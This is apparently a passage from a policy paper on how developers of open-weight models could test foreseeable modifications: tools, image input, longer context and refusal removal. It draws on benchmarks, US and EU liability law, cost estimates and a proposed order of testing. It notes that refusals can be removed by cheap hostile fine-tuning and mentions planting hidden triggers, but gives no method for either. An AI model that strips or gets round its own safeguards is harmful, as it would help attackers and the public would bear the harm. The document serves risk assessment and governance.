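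Chacko and Islam (2026), in *When Skills Don't Help*, tested a different addition called "skills", which are packages of written instructions that an agent loads when it needs them. Skills raise success rates by an average of 16.2 points across other fields. On offensive cybersecurity tasks, success rates with no skills and with the full set differed by 8.9 points, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.71), and in one setting skills made the agent worse. Chacko and Islam think written advice could add little because the agent already got prompt, precise feedback on its mistakes from its tools.

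That explanation is plausible, but the result is weak evidence for it. If an 8.9-point difference could easily be due to chance, the experiment was too small to rule out a useful gain.

### What image input adds

In the July 2026 version of SecureBio's virology test, 172 of the 279 questions require images, which gives a rough idea of how much laboratory work needs sight. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer Reflection left out those 172 questions when it tested Beam, its first open-weight model, and 12 rival models, including Kimi K2.6, which accepts images. Beam answered 52% of the remaining 107 questions correctly, compared with 21.1% for human experts. Its score on the whole test could have been anywhere from 20% to 82%, depending on how it would have done on the image questions.

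Reflection also used SecureBio's text-only tests of molecular biology, advanced biological reasoning and knowledge of human pathogens. This is consistent with the idea that a model can do much of the planning and recall with text alone, but that working out why an experiment failed requires images of a culture or an instrument reading. That division is only approximate, because test writers may choose text for convenience. Image input probably matters less in cybersecurity, where code, logs and command output are already text.

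The gain depends heavily on which questions the testers ask. *NoteVQA* (2026) gives an extreme example with everyday questions. On 367 questions written to depend on a picture, a Qwen3.5 model scored 20.7% without the pictures and 97.0% with them. On 375 questions written to be answerable from the text alone, it scored 98.4% without pictures.

*Science Edge Evaluation* (2026) covers more models and harder material. Its 28 models answered 35.5% of 1,116 science questions correctly with images and 21.0% without, a gap of 14.5 points. Only 9.2% of the text-only runs produced a response noting that a needed image was missing. A tester who leaves questions that need images in a text-only test will therefore get mostly confident guesses.

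Image input can also make results worse. *ChemArgus* (2026) compares images with text on chemistry problems. On whole problems, images raised three models' scores by 0.4 to 2.0 points and lowered four models' scores by 6.5 to 7.7 points. The difference seems to depend on how well each model interprets images. An attacker whose model has a poor image encoder could use text instead whenever it contains the same information, so a lower score with images doesn't make the modified model safer.

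The most useful comparison for a developer of text-only models is in *ScienceArena* (Zhao, Shi and colleagues, 2026), which tested 12 models that accept images on 12 questions from physics, chemistry and biology olympiads. Each model was tested under three conditions, and the average scores were 72.75% with the original image, 71.73% with a checked written description of it, and 49.85% with neither. Having the image raised scores by 22.9 points (95% confidence interval 20.0 to 25.8). The difference between the image and the description was too small to distinguish from chance, except in chemistry, where scores were about 5 points higher with the image.

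With only 12 questions, a different set could give quite different numbers. But if the result holds more widely, an outsider doesn't need to train an image encoder onto a text-only model, because a separate vision model could describe each picture for it. Zhao and colleagues recommend this arrangement for ordinary scientific work. Their descriptions had passed a quality check, so unchecked ones would probably work somewhat less well.

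The finding also supports having an expert describe the pictures during a test for dangerous capabilities, at least to get a first estimate. If the image questions in the virology test gained 22.9 points, as the olympiad questions did, the whole test would gain about 14 points, because 62% of its questions need images. Olympiad diagrams are cleaner than laboratory photographs, so this estimate is only a reason to run the test.

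Removing the images from a test doesn't reliably show which steps need sight. *MicroVQA* (2025), a benchmark of microscope images, warns that models can often guess an answer from the wording of a question. Someone facing the same problem in a laboratory has no such wording to rely on, so they would still need to see what they were working with.

These studies mostly measured models whose developers had built in image support. An image encoder that an outsider adds may work less well, as it did in gpt-oss-20b and GLM-5.2, so the gains above are better treated as estimates of what a good retrofit could achieve.

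### What longer context adds

Beam has a million-token context window, but Reflection limited most models to 256,000 tokens in its biology tests, and gpt-oss-120b to its maximum of 128,000. SecureBio's knowledge tests consist of separate questions that fit easily into any of these windows, so a longer window could hardly change the scores.

Reflection also tested the models as agents on a task from *ABC-Bench* (2026), SecureBio's set of biology tasks that require software. The models had to design DNA fragments for ten target sequences. The scaffold cut down an agent's history when it reached 100,000 tokens, so even the models with long context windows had limited memory. Three of the 13 models still succeeded in every scored attempt, and 11 of the 13, including Beam, solved each target at least once in three tries. A million-token window could therefore have improved these results very little.

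So a developer can't learn from these tests whether longer context is dangerous. It could matter for work that involves more material, such as finding a flaw in a large program. At about ten tokens a line, a program of 50,000 lines takes up 500,000 tokens, which is too many for the example model as shipped but would fit into the million-token version. With the whole program in context, a model might detect that the code in two distant files relies on conflicting assumptions.

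If the program had a million lines, it would take up 10 million tokens and would not fit in either version's context window. Either version would have to search the files and keep notes, and the longer window would mainly reduce how often the model had to look things up again. A scaffold with good search might then give most of the benefit without any change to the model.

Search helps much more with some text than with others. Davidson and colleagues discuss a system that retrieved similar passages while a model predicted text. Retrieval gave the same improvement as multiplying training compute by 43 on one collection of text and by between 8 and 17 on another, but it gave almost none on two others.

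To separate the effects of context length and tools, testers could run the same model with a short and a long window, each with and without search and note-taking. If the long window helps only when the model can't search, a developer could test the model with the scaffold and skip the context extension. DeepSeek's scaffold comparison gave every run a million-token window, so it doesn't show how much window length matters. Harmless programs with known flaws would be enough for a first test.

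### Several additions at once

The combined gain from several additions may differ from the sum of their separate gains. The gains can overlap, or one addition can make another more useful. Chacko and Islam suspect that the gains from skills and good tools overlap. Davidson and colleagues expected diminishing returns from combining several enhancements for the same task, but found few studies that measured the enhancements both separately and together.

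AlphaCode, a programming system from 2022, is a partial exception. Its developers added six techniques in turn to a model with a billion parameters, and the share of problems it solved rose from 6.7% to 12.2%. Most of the rise came from two techniques, and the score fell by less than a percentage point after each of three others. The version with all six scored 0.2 points below the best version, so a tester who tried only the full version would have barely underestimated the best score.

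Wang and colleagues designed their biology study partly to separate the effect of tools from the effect of repeated revision. The average scores were:

| | At most one revision | Up to four rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Without tools | 0.359 | 0.371 |
| With tools | 0.407 | 0.475 |

More rounds without tools added 0.012, and one round with tools added 0.048. More rounds with tools added 0.116. The separate gains sum to only 0.060, so almost half of the combined gain seems to depend on having both. That would make sense, because tools give a model something new to react to in each round, and without them it keeps reconsidering the same guesses.

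The figure for more rounds without tools is very unreliable. The effect ranged from −1.19 to +0.61 across the 15 models, with a standard deviation of 0.38. The standard error of the average is therefore about 0.1, larger than the 0.056 left to explain, so Wang and colleagues don't claim that the content of the tool results caused the improvement.

Image input and tools might also work better together. A model that can see a photograph of a failed experiment can suggest what went wrong, and one that can also control equipment could try a fix and check the next photograph. Neither Reflection nor Wang and colleagues gave models both images and tools in their biology tests.

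A developer that measures each addition separately could therefore miss that together they push a model over a threshold. Suppose the example model scores 45 against a threshold of 60, tools add 6 points and image input adds 5. The sum is 56, which is below the threshold. If combining them adds another 5 points, the model reaches 61.

### A higher score and a crossed threshold

Some danger tests no longer have a useful threshold for a retrofit to cross. Reflection ran Beam on four SecureBio tests without tools or images, and it beat the expert reference on all of them:

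| Test | Beam | Expert reference |
|---|---|---|
| Molecular biology | 48.5% | 33% |
| Advanced biological reasoning | 37.9% | 14% |
| Virology (text questions only) | 52% | 21.1% |
| Human pathogens | 61% | 31% |

All 13 models in the comparison, including gpt-oss-120b, beat the expert reference score on human pathogens. Reflection still judged that Beam would have only a "Limited" effect on the risk of biological weapons. It had a reasonable case for not using expert scores as the threshold, since answering questions well is different from doing laboratory work or helping someone else do it. But if beating experts on the test doesn't mean a model has crossed the threshold, gaining ten more points from image input won't show whether it has.

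It is also hard to judge danger from the protein-design scores, because Wang and colleagues scored one change to a protein at a time and make no claim about effects in living organisms. A more direct test would have novices attempt a harmless laboratory task, some with the released model and others with the modified one, and compare how many in each group finish.

A small gain in reliability at each step can also greatly raise the chance of completing a long task. Suppose a cyberattack takes 20 steps and any failure ends the attempt. A model that completes each step with 90% reliability would succeed about 12% of the time. If a better scaffold raised that reliability to 95%, the model would succeed about 36% of the time, roughly three times as often. A test of single steps would show only the five-point gain.

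## Which modifications count as foreseeable

A developer that agrees to test modified versions of its model has to decide which modifications to test. The usual answer is the foreseeable ones, which include some the developer doesn't want but not every possible change.

A modification is foreseeable if a competent developer, using what it could find out before release, would see a realistic chance of somebody making it within a stated period. This is a stricter test than whether the modification is possible, which requires only that someone could make it work with unlimited money and talent. A modification with a 10% chance of being made can be foreseeable, even though it isn't likely in the sense of having a chance above, say, one half. The developer also doesn't have to intend users to make the modification. The removal of refusals, for example, can be nearly certain even if nobody at the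 company intends it.

A developer can't dismiss a modification just because the typical user would never make it, since a popular model has many users. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month. If each download independently had a one-in-a-million chance of leading to a particular modification, the chance of at least one such modification in a month would be about 95%.

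A modification can also be foreseeable even if its effect is not. A developer may be sure that somebody will add image input but have no idea how well the modified model will interpret a photograph of a failed experiment, and would run the test to find out.

### How courts treat modified products

US states differ on whether manufacturers are liable when customers alter their products, a question courts have argued over for decades. In Robinson, a 1980 New York case, an employer cut a hole in the safety gate of a plastic-moulding machine, and the machine badly injured a worker's hand. The manufacturer won even though it had known what its customer was doing. Abdus-Salaam (2014), writing for the state's highest court in *Hoover v New Holland N. Am., Inc*, restated the rule that a manufacturer isn't liable for a change that destroys a key safety feature, "however foreseeable that modification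 may have been".

In the *Hoover* case, the companies that made and sold a tractor-driven post-hole digger lost even though a farmer had removed its safety shield. The plastic shield, which covered some of the rotating parts, kept hitting the ground and broke up, and the farmer took it off and didn't buy a $40 replacement. Later the machine caught a 16-year-old girl's jacket and severed her arm. An engineer admitted that the shield sometimes touched the ground in trials, but the companies had never tested whether it would survive that. The jury awarded $8.8 million and put 67% of the fault on the companies. The court let the verdict stand because the jury could find that the shield was badly designed from the start. One judge dissented, arguing that the machine had been safe as long as the shield stayed on.

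A developer could cite *Robinson* and compare removing a model's refusals to cutting the hole in the gate, while an injured person could cite *Hoover* and compare the refusals to the plastic shield. Casper and colleagues point out that even when a model resists thousands of steps of hostile fine-tuning, the attack may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. A safeguard that weak could look defective on the day of release. Retrofits fit the comparison less well, since adding an image encoder destroys no safety feature. New York also doesn't require manufacturers to insure against owners adapting a product to their own uses.

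By contrast, Arizona Legislature's *12-683. Affirmative defenses* protects a manufacturer when the later modification that caused the harm "was not reasonably foreseeable", so the manufacturer can still be liable for a foreseeable one. Open Casebook's *Products Liability* reprints an Arizona decision, Anderson v. Nissei, about a bottle-making machine from which somebody had removed the guards. The verdict assigned 25% of the fault to the worker who put his arm in the machine and 21% to the manufacturer. The trial judge threw out the verdict, but the appeal judges restored it.

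Under the Arizona Legislature's *12-681. Definitions*, a modification is foreseeable only if an "ordinary and prudent" user would be expected to make it and an ordinary and prudent manufacturer should have anticipated it. The Louisiana Legislature's *RS 9:2800.54* also extends design liability to a "reasonably anticipated alteration or modification". But according to the law firm Adams and Reese's note on a recent case, *Warning! Clear Labels Lead to Better Defense Protection for Manufacturers in Louisiana*, the state's courts don't hold manufacturers liable for every conceivable foreseeable use, especially one that the label warns against.

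Warnings also decided a Maryland-law case in Open Casebook. A man took the blade guards off a new saw, despite at least seven warnings, and lost part of his thumb. The court held that manufacturers have no duty to predict that customers will defy clear warnings.

These rules are a poor fit for dangerous capability assessments, which concern people who are neither ordinary nor prudent. A warning label won't stop somebody who wants to build a weapon. Liability law mostly decides who pays an injured person after an accident, and it can leave out rare and malicious users because other laws deal with them. A release test has to include them, since one such user could cause most of the harm.

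### The new European directive

The European Union has rewritten its product liability law to cover software. The new directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 (Council of the European Union, 2024), which is also the deadline for national laws (EU Monitor, *Directive 2024/2853*, 2024). It excludes free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, so it will not cover some open-weight releases.

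The directive limits foreseeable use to what could result from "lawful and readily predictable human behaviour". That excludes making a bioweapon, but a company's liability for a defective product isn't reduced when a third party exploits a security flaw in it. Courts must also consider the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with the product in question. A search engine or a code terminal attached to a language model fits that description quite well.

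Anyone who substantially modifies a product and then supplies it can be liable as its manufacturer. Where product safety rules set no threshold of their own, a modification counts as substantial only if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer did not foresee in its first risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard, changes an existing one or raises the risk.

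Relying on the developer's own list of foreseeable changes could give developers a reason to keep that list short. Suppose the example model's developer writes in its risk assessment that outsiders will add image input. A company that later adds it could argue that its change was foreseen, that it therefore made no substantial modification, and that it isn't the manufacturer of the result. That argument would be harder to make if the developer had left image input out of its assessment. It is unclear how courts will read the clause.

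The directive handles ignorance better. A manufacturer can escape liability by proving that the most advanced knowledge accessible at the time, not just its own, would not have revealed the defect. Applied to open-weight models, this standard would stop a developer from using ignorance of a modification method as a defence if anyone could have read about it.

Firearms regulation offers a closer comparison than liability law. ATF, the US firearms agency, classified the KG-9 pistol as a machine gun under a definition that covers weapons whose design allows fully automatic fire after "simple modification or elimination of existing component parts". The agency did not need to estimate how many owners would make the change. The presidential order behind the NTIA report used similar wording for AI, covering models that "could be easily modified" to perform dangerous tasks well. Neither phrase is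 much help until someone decides which modifications count as simple or easy.

### Precedent and timing

Seven criteria could help decide which modifications count as foreseeable. A modification might count because someone has already made it to a similar model, the method is public, it costs little compared with the original training, or many people have the skill to make it. It might also count because the developer invites it in its documentation or plans it for a later version. Finally, the harm might be so severe that even an unlikely modification should be tested.

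Precedent is the strongest evidence that a modification is foreseeable, because it shows that the change works and that someone wanted it enough to make it. Precedent establishes that adding image input to the example model is foreseeable. Lee and colleagues attached an image encoder to GLM-5.2, a text-only model almost four times as large as the example model, and the InternVL project did the same with gpt-oss-20b.

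The delay between a model's release and its first public retrofit can be short. InternVL's version of gpt-oss-20b came out 21 days after the original. GLM-5.2 was public by July 2026, when Britain's AI Security Institute published test results for it, and Lee and colleagues' version followed at least two months later. A scaffold may involve no delay, because software written for earlier models can often run a new one on the day it is released.

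Two image retrofits are too few to establish a typical delay. Others may have been made earlier but not published, since someone preparing an attack would have no reason to announce a modified model. On the other hand, an early retrofit may work poorly, as InternVL's somewhat disappointing results with gpt-oss-20b suggest, so the first good version could take much longer than 21 days.

Relying on precedent misses modifications that nobody has made yet. Before anyone had connected a language model to a search engine, a developer using this standard would have had no reason to test search, although a handful of written examples were later enough to get a frozen model to search Wikipedia. It is also unclear how similar the earlier model must be to count as precedent. Xu and colleagues extended the context of a model with 8 billion parameters, and the example model has 200 billion.

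Courts have the same trouble deciding how much weight to give past accidents. In the Arizona case, the injured worker had evidence that users regularly removed the guards, while the saw's owner knew of only one similar accident, about fifteen years earlier, among thousands of saws sold. Considering how often accidents have happened is reasonable for saws, because one careless owner injures one person. With open weights, one person can share a modified copy with everyone else, so one good example of a modification should be enough to make it foreseeable.

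### Published methods, cost and skill

Developers can foresee a modification earlier from a published method than from a precedent. Peng and colleagues published YaRN, a method for extending a model's context window, in 2023. From then on, the developer of any model with rotary position encoding had reason to expect that outsiders would try it, even if nobody had yet demonstrated it on that model.

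A published method should not be enough to make a modification foreseeable, because researchers publish methods for almost everything. Casper and colleagues list pruning, merging models, compressing their weights, planting hidden triggers and training one model on another's outputs among the changes known to weaken safety. All of these would count as foreseeable under that standard, and so would training a large model from scratch, which only a few companies could pay for.

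Cost narrows the list of foreseeable modifications. The table lists estimated costs for several changes to the example model, assuming each processor costs $3 an hour and sustains 400 trillion operations a second. On the same assumptions, the original training took 12.5 million processor-hours and cost about $37.5 million.

| Change | Processor-hours | Cost | Share of original training |
|---|---|---|---|
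| Adding a scaffold | none for training | software work only | 0% |
| Training an image connector | about 160 | about $500 | 0.001% |
| Extending context to a million tokens | about 32,000 | about $96,000 | 0.3% |
| Further pretraining with half the original compute | 6.25 million | about $19 million | 50% |

The connector estimate uses the amount of data in Lee and colleagues' experiment, about 147,000 conversations, and assumes 2,000 tokens in each. The language model stays frozen, so each token costs four operations per parameter instead of six:

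4 × 200 billion × 147,000 × 2,000 = 2.4 × 10^20 operations.

The context estimate is Xu and colleagues' shortest run, 5 hours on 256 processors, multiplied by 25 for the larger model. That is probably too high for the same amount of text, because the work of comparing distant tokens grows more slowly than the number of parameters. But a team might also need more text than the one billion tokens Xu and colleagues used. Peng and colleagues' figure of about 0.1% of the original training data would be 15 billion tokens for the example model.

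These figures leave out wages and failed attempts, which could easily cost more than the successful run. But even if the connector cost a hundred times as much, it would come to $50,000, well within the seven-figure budget that OpenAI assumed for its attacker.

A limit on foreseeable modifications works better as a dollar amount, tied to the attacker the developer has in mind, than as a share of the original training cost. The share is a poor measure of who can afford a change. Repeating half the training of a model with a billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, would cost about $6,000, which many hobbyists could pay. A 1% limit would exclude that change, yet for a billion-dollar training run it would include changes costing up to $10 million.

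Computing may not be the main expense either. Fine-tuning the example model on a few thousand unpublished laboratory records would take very little computing, but someone would first have to obtain the records. Casper and colleagues say it is unclear how much the difficulty of obtaining training data holds attackers back. A test that counts only computing costs would therefore rank this among the easiest modifications, which could be badly wrong.

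Inexpensive modifications can have large effects. Casper and colleagues cite work in which fine-tuning a model on a few examples and letting it reason for longer improved its abilities well beyond those advertised.

Counting the people with the skill to make a modification is a good way to judge whether a scaffold is foreseeable. Many programmers can write software that runs a model's commands, and some of them will have bad intentions. The method works less well for image connectors and longer context, which take some experience in machine learning. A developer that asked whether most of its users could train a connector would correctly conclude that they couldn't, but would miss the one team that trains it for all of them. Arizona law's "ordinary user" standard therefore doesn't suit these modifications.

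### What the developer writes and plans

If a developer's documents explain how to make a change, the developer can hardly call it unforeseeable. New York courts apply a similar rule. A manufacturer is normally not liable for other people's alterations, but *Birriel v F.L. Smithe Machine Co., Inc* describes an exception where the manufacturer purposely made the product to "permit or encourage" use without a safety feature. OpenAI released gpt-oss with basic scaffolds for browsing and running Python, so testing the model with both was the obvious thing to do.

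The European directive goes further, because it treats a modification as within the manufacturer's control if the manufacturer "authorises or consents to" it. Most open licences let people modify the weights. On a very broad reading, such a licence consents to every change anyone makes, which would make the original developer responsible for far more than it could test. A narrower reading, in which consent means approving a particular kind of change, seems more sensible.

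A developer's documents are good evidence that a modification is foreseeable, but a modification they leave out may be just as foreseeable. If developers only had to test the modifications they invite, a developer could avoid the extra work by deleting the page on tool use or forbidding image input in the licence. Outsiders would make those modifications anyway, and an honest user, such as a hospital connecting the model to its own records, would lose the instructions that help it do so safely.

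A developer's plans can also help show which modifications are foreseeable. If the developer of the example model intends to add image input next year, it thinks the feature is feasible and useful, and may have an encoder ready to attach. Testing that version early would also give the developer a head start on its next release. But the developer might plan to add images by retraining the whole model, which few outsiders could do. Plans are also secret and easy to change, so a rule based on them would need to give someone outside the company the right to see them.

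### Severe but unlikely changes

Severity doesn't make a change more foreseeable, but it can make a less probable one worth testing. Let *p* be the chance that somebody makes the change, *q* the chance that the result is dangerous in a way that the test would catch, and *H* the harm that catching it would prevent. The test is worth its cost *C* if

p × q × H > C.

Suppose the chance of the change, *p*, is 2%, the chance that it produces a dangerous result is 10%, and the harm would be $10 billion. The expected harm is then $20 million, so a $1 million test would clearly be worth running. Even if *p* were 0.1%, the developer would break even. Maryland's courts reason similarly about warnings, asking whether the benefits of more detail outweigh the costs.

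Multiplying a modification's probability, *p*, by the harm it could cause works well for fine-tuning on private biology data, which few people could do and which might help one of them a great deal. But nobody knows these numbers, so people can justify testing a modification or skipping the test by changing either estimate tenfold. Severity alone would put almost every imaginable change on the list, because a large language model could conceivably contribute to a very large disaster in many ways. The developer should therefore have to explain in a sentence or two how the change would help cause the harm.

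### Six changes to the example model

To apply the criteria, suppose the developer's documents explain how to connect the model to web search but mention no other modifications. The developer is planning a later version with image input, a million-token context and more general training. A change counts as cheap if it costs less than $1 million.

| Change | Done before | Public method | Cheap | Many have the skill | Invited | Planned | Severe harm plausible |
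|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Code terminal | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Image connector | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Million-token context | On a small model | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear |
| Expert fine-tuning on private biology data | Partly | Yes | Computing only | No | No | No | Yes |
| Further pretraining with half the original compute | In small runs | Yes | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |

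Web search and the code terminal both count as foreseeable under any sensible combination of the criteria. The criterion about documents still treats them differently for no good reason, since a terminal is more useful than a search engine to someone breaking into a network. The criterion about plans excludes both because the developer has no further work to do on them, but it includes the half-compute training run, which would cost an outsider about $19 million.

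For open-weight models, foreseeable modifications should include any that the best team likely to publish its work could make, not only those within reach of ordinary users. An image connector and a longer context both count by this standard, though ordinary users could not add either. It is less certain that both need a full test. The evidence that longer context adds to dangerous capabilities is thin, and a developer might reasonably begin with a small trial.

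Private biology data is the hardest case. The fine-tuning experiments on Evo 2 and gpt-oss show the general approach, but the developer doesn't have the private data and can't know what is in it. The developer could foresee that a biology company will train the model on its own records and publish the result, as METR suggested, but couldn't reproduce that result. The best it can do is fine-tune on the closest data it can get and leave a margin for the difference between that data and the private data.

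Further pretraining at this scale is possible with a public method, but it would exceed a seven-figure budget. It would also use more than one-third of the original training compute, the threshold at which European Union guidance treats the modifier as the provider of a new model. A developer could reasonably leave testing of this change to whoever pays for it, unless the developer knows of a particular buyer with such plans.

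### What a rule would have to settle

A workable rule could count a change as foreseeable if work published by the release date shows that a competent team could make it within a stated budget, including the cost of data. An earlier example of the change would be strong evidence of this, but would not be required. Testers could use the developer's documents and plans to add changes to the list of foreseeable ones, but never to remove them. They would test the most severe changes first, and could occasionally include a severe change that is not on the list.

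The budget is the most important number in such a rule. With a budget of $10,000, the example model's developer would test tools and image input. At $1 million, it would add longer context. At $20 million, it would also have to consider the half-compute run. An attacker profile like the one Zhang proposes would make the choice of budget explicit.

Someone also has to maintain the list of foreseeable modifications. A developer knows its own model best, but it benefits from leaving modifications out, and the European directive may strengthen that incentive. An outside body could publish a standard list each year and let developers argue that a particular modification doesn't apply to their model. The research on tampering attacks that Casper and colleagues call for would be a natural basis for the list.

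Developers will not test every foreseeable change, but they could still tell users which ones they left out. US law also offers a parallel for this. In a New York case excerpted in vLex's *Liriano v. Hobart Corp*, the court refused to hold that a substantial modification always rules out a claim for failure to warn. A note that nobody has tested the model with image input would be useful to a hospital, but it would not stop an attacker.

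The last decision is how far ahead to look. If there is a 4% chance each month that somebody makes a given change, the chance is 12% over three months, 39% over a year and 62% over two years. The change is therefore unlikely within one year but likely within two. The European directive ends most liability ten years after a product reaches the market, which is far too long for a forecast about AI.

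Looking one or two years ahead is easier to defend. Open models trail the best closed ones by less than a year, so by then an attacker will probably have a stronger open model to start from, and modifying the old one will add little to the risk. This assumes that developers keep publishing stronger models. If they stopped, perhaps because the models had become too dangerous to release, the last open model would stay attractive to attackers for much longer, and its developer would have needed to look further ahead.

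Within the chosen period, the developer can test only with methods that already exist, so the safety margin has to cover next year's encoders and scaffolds. Falling prices are easier to allow for. If computing became half as expensive within two years, the half-compute run on the example model would cost about $9.4 million, which an attacker with a seven-figure budget could just afford.

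## What the extra tests cost and how to limit them

A rule with a $1 million budget would require the example model's developer to test it with tools, image input and longer context. Building those versions costs little compared with training the model, but running the tests, paying experts and waiting for results can cost more than building them. Most published cost figures come from harmless tasks, so the cost of assessing dangerous capabilities has to be estimated from them.

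### Building the modified versions

The earlier estimates for the example model were about $500 for an image connector and $96,000 for a million-token context. Both assume low-budget methods, and more thorough ones cost more. *LLaVA-OneVision-1.5* (2025) reports adding image input to a Qwen3 model of about 8 billion parameters within a computing budget of $16,000. The main stage retrained the whole system on 85 million captioned images, using 128 processors for 3.7 days. If the cost grows in proportion to the number of parameters, the same training would cost about $400,000 for the example model.

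*Apertus 1.5* (2026) describes a similarly thorough way to lengthen context, going from 8,192 to 262,144 tokens in four steps of 50 to 63 billion tokens each. Training the example model on 200 billion tokens would take

6 × 200 billion × 200 billion = 2.4 × 10^23 operations,

or about $500,000 on the same assumptions about processor speed and price as before.

Building both retrofits would cost between $100,000 and $900,000, up to 2.4% of the original training cost. An attacker with the seven-figure budget OpenAI assumed could also afford the thorough methods, so a developer that tests only the lean versions needs to leave a margin for the difference between the two.

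### Running the tests

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, ran nine models on nine sets of agent tasks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) lists what it costs to put one agent through a whole test once:

| Test | What it covers | Cost |
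|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified Mini | 50 programming problems | $4 to $1,600 |
| GAIA | research questions that need tools | $7.80 to $2,829 |
| PaperBench | reproducing 20 machine learning papers | about $9,500 |

Some of the variation in cost comes from the choice of scaffold. In one comparison that Hugging Face cites, the cost of identical tasks varied 33-fold between scaffolds. The modifications also make each attempt more expensive. Models in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (2026) read two to five times as many tokens when they had tools, and *You don't need long context* (2026) finds that a long input can make generating text up to seven times as expensive on leading open-weight models.

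Repeating the tests multiplies the cost again. Running each test eight times would have raised the cost of the $40,000 project to about $320,000. Tests for dangerous behavior need repeating because a single run will often miss something the model does one time in ten.

*Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) reports a median cost of about $800 to run one agent on eight benchmarks. At that rate, testing eight versions of the example model eight times each would cost roughly $51,000. This estimate assumes commercial prices and harmless tasks. A developer running its own model pays for processors instead, but it may also have to build secure test networks, which could cost far more than the runs.

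### Expert graders and human trials

Long answers about pathogens need expert graders. Suppose three experts each spend 15 minutes on each of 200 answers, at $150 an hour. Grading one version would cost $22,500, and grading eight would cost $180,000, more than three times the estimated cost of running them.

An AI grader is cheaper than human experts but can't establish whether a model has crossed a threshold. When Jin and colleagues compared one with three experts, it rated answers 18.4 points more harmful than the experts did on a 100-point scale, though it ranked the answers in a broadly similar order. A developer could still use an AI grader to compare the same model with and without an image encoder, since much of the bias should cancel out. Experts would then grade only the versions that come close to the threshold.

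Human trials are expensive. One by the research organisation Active Site cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year (METR, 2026). In it, 153 novices spent eight weeks on basic laboratory tasks, some with AI and some with only the internet. METR estimates that SecureBio's virology test cost $0.4 million and that LAB-Bench, the set of biology tests that includes ProtocolQA, cost $2.9 million. Those tests can be reused on new models, although models now beat most of them within months.

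Adding a modified model to such a trial would cost less than another $1.9 million, because most of the cost is fixed once the participants are there. But splitting 153 people into three groups instead of two would make each comparison about 22% less precise. The trial found no significant effect on whether participants completed all the main tasks, so a small gain from image input would be easy to miss. 40% of the participants never uploaded an image, though the models could process images.

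Trials like this vary widely in size. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed people who had worked on 16 of them, with between under 20 and nearly 5,000 participants and a median of 110. Smaller trials can still be useful. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), researchers at Los Alamos, a US government laboratory, argue for describing in detail how AI changes what novices do instead of aiming for statistical power. A trial of this kind could show a developer whether people act on a model's interpretation of a photograph, but it wouldn't produce a score to compare with a threshold.

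### Delay and the hazard inside the company

METR says AI companies usually finish a model only days or a few weeks before they plan to launch it. Four frontier models came out while the novices were in the laboratory. Automated tests are much quicker. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues cut evaluation from weeks to hours by running tasks on hundreds of machines at once. The developer could also build its scaffold and test its image connector on an unfinished version of the model, so that the finished model would need only a short round of training and testing.

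Building the worst-case version creates a hazard that is hard to quantify. A model with no refusals, a terminal and extra training in cyberattacks could be stolen or do damage during a test. In their tool tests, Jin and colleagues kept the model in an isolated sandbox without internet access and had a switch to stop runaway commands. A model in such a sandbox can't search the live web, so a developer testing search would need a stored collection of pages.

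A thief gains fairly little from stealing a cheaply modified copy of a model if the developer later publishes the original weights, because anyone could then make another. A stolen copy is most dangerous when the test finds a serious problem and the developer withholds the model. The developer should therefore decide before the test who can access the modified weights and when to delete them.

### A cheaper order of testing

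Three optional additions give 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions, seven of them beyond the shipped one. A fourth addition would raise the seven to 15. The developer can avoid testing most of these by starting with the version that has everything:

1. Remove the model's refusals and build the fullest version, with tools, image input and long context.
2. Run inexpensive tests on that version.
3. If it stays clearly below the danger threshold, stop.
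4. If it doesn't, run the full tests. If those also put it near or above the threshold, remove one addition at a time to find the cause.

How far below the threshold counts as "clearly below" depends on how accurate the inexpensive tests are. *PACE* (2026) predicts agents' scores on four benchmarks with an average error under 4%, at less than 1% of the full cost. If the average error is 4 points on a 100-point test and the errors follow a bell curve, a developer that wants 95% confidence needs a predicted score at least 8 points below the threshold. With a threshold of 60, it could stop testing at a predicted score of 48 but not at 55. It would also need a larger margin to allow for later improvements in scaffolds.

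PACE predicts differences between models, so it might miss what a better scaffold does for one model. Hugging Face describes a method that uses fewer tasks, keeping only those that were solved in 30% to 70% of past attempts. This makes agent tests two to three and a half times cheaper without changing the ranking of models much. But a release decision depends on the score itself, and the discarded hard tasks may be the closest to a real attack, so a screening test for dangerous capabilities should keep some of them. *EarlyEval* (2026) saves money without discarding hard tasks by predicting an agent's result before the agent finishes the task.

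Suppose the fullest version of the example model scores 63 in the full tests, against a threshold of 60. The developer removes each addition in turn (the scores are invented):

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Everything | 63 |
| Without tools | 51 |
| Without image input | 61 |
| Without long context | 63 |

Tools account for most of the danger. The developer should test the model with tools alone, because that version needs no training and almost any programmer could build it. That makes five versions to test instead of eight.

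Removing one addition at a time can miss a cause when two additions do the same job, as search and long context might. Removing both might cut the score by ten points even though removing either one alone may change nothing. If no single removal makes much difference but the version with all the additions scores far above the shipped one, the developer should remove additions in pairs.

Knowing the cause shows how easily outsiders could reach the dangerous version, and it may suggest a remedy, such as filtering the training data further. It doesn't make the release safe, though, because outsiders can put the part back.

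### When additions make a model worse

This procedure assumes that an addition never lowers performance. If that were true, the fullest version would score at least as high as every other version, so a good result for that version would clear all eight.

Adding tools can make a model less accurate. In *When Tools Get in the Way*, Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) asked six models 500 simple questions with and without a related tool that the questions didn't need. With the tool, the share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. One model correctly named an instrument for measuring wind when it had no tool, but when it had a weather tool, it replied that it could only provide weather information. Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy fell from 94.8% to 38.0%, while gpt-oss-20b's fell by only about one percentage point. *Beyond Static Tools* (2026) also found that going from 100 to 500 tools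 sometimes lowered accuracy.

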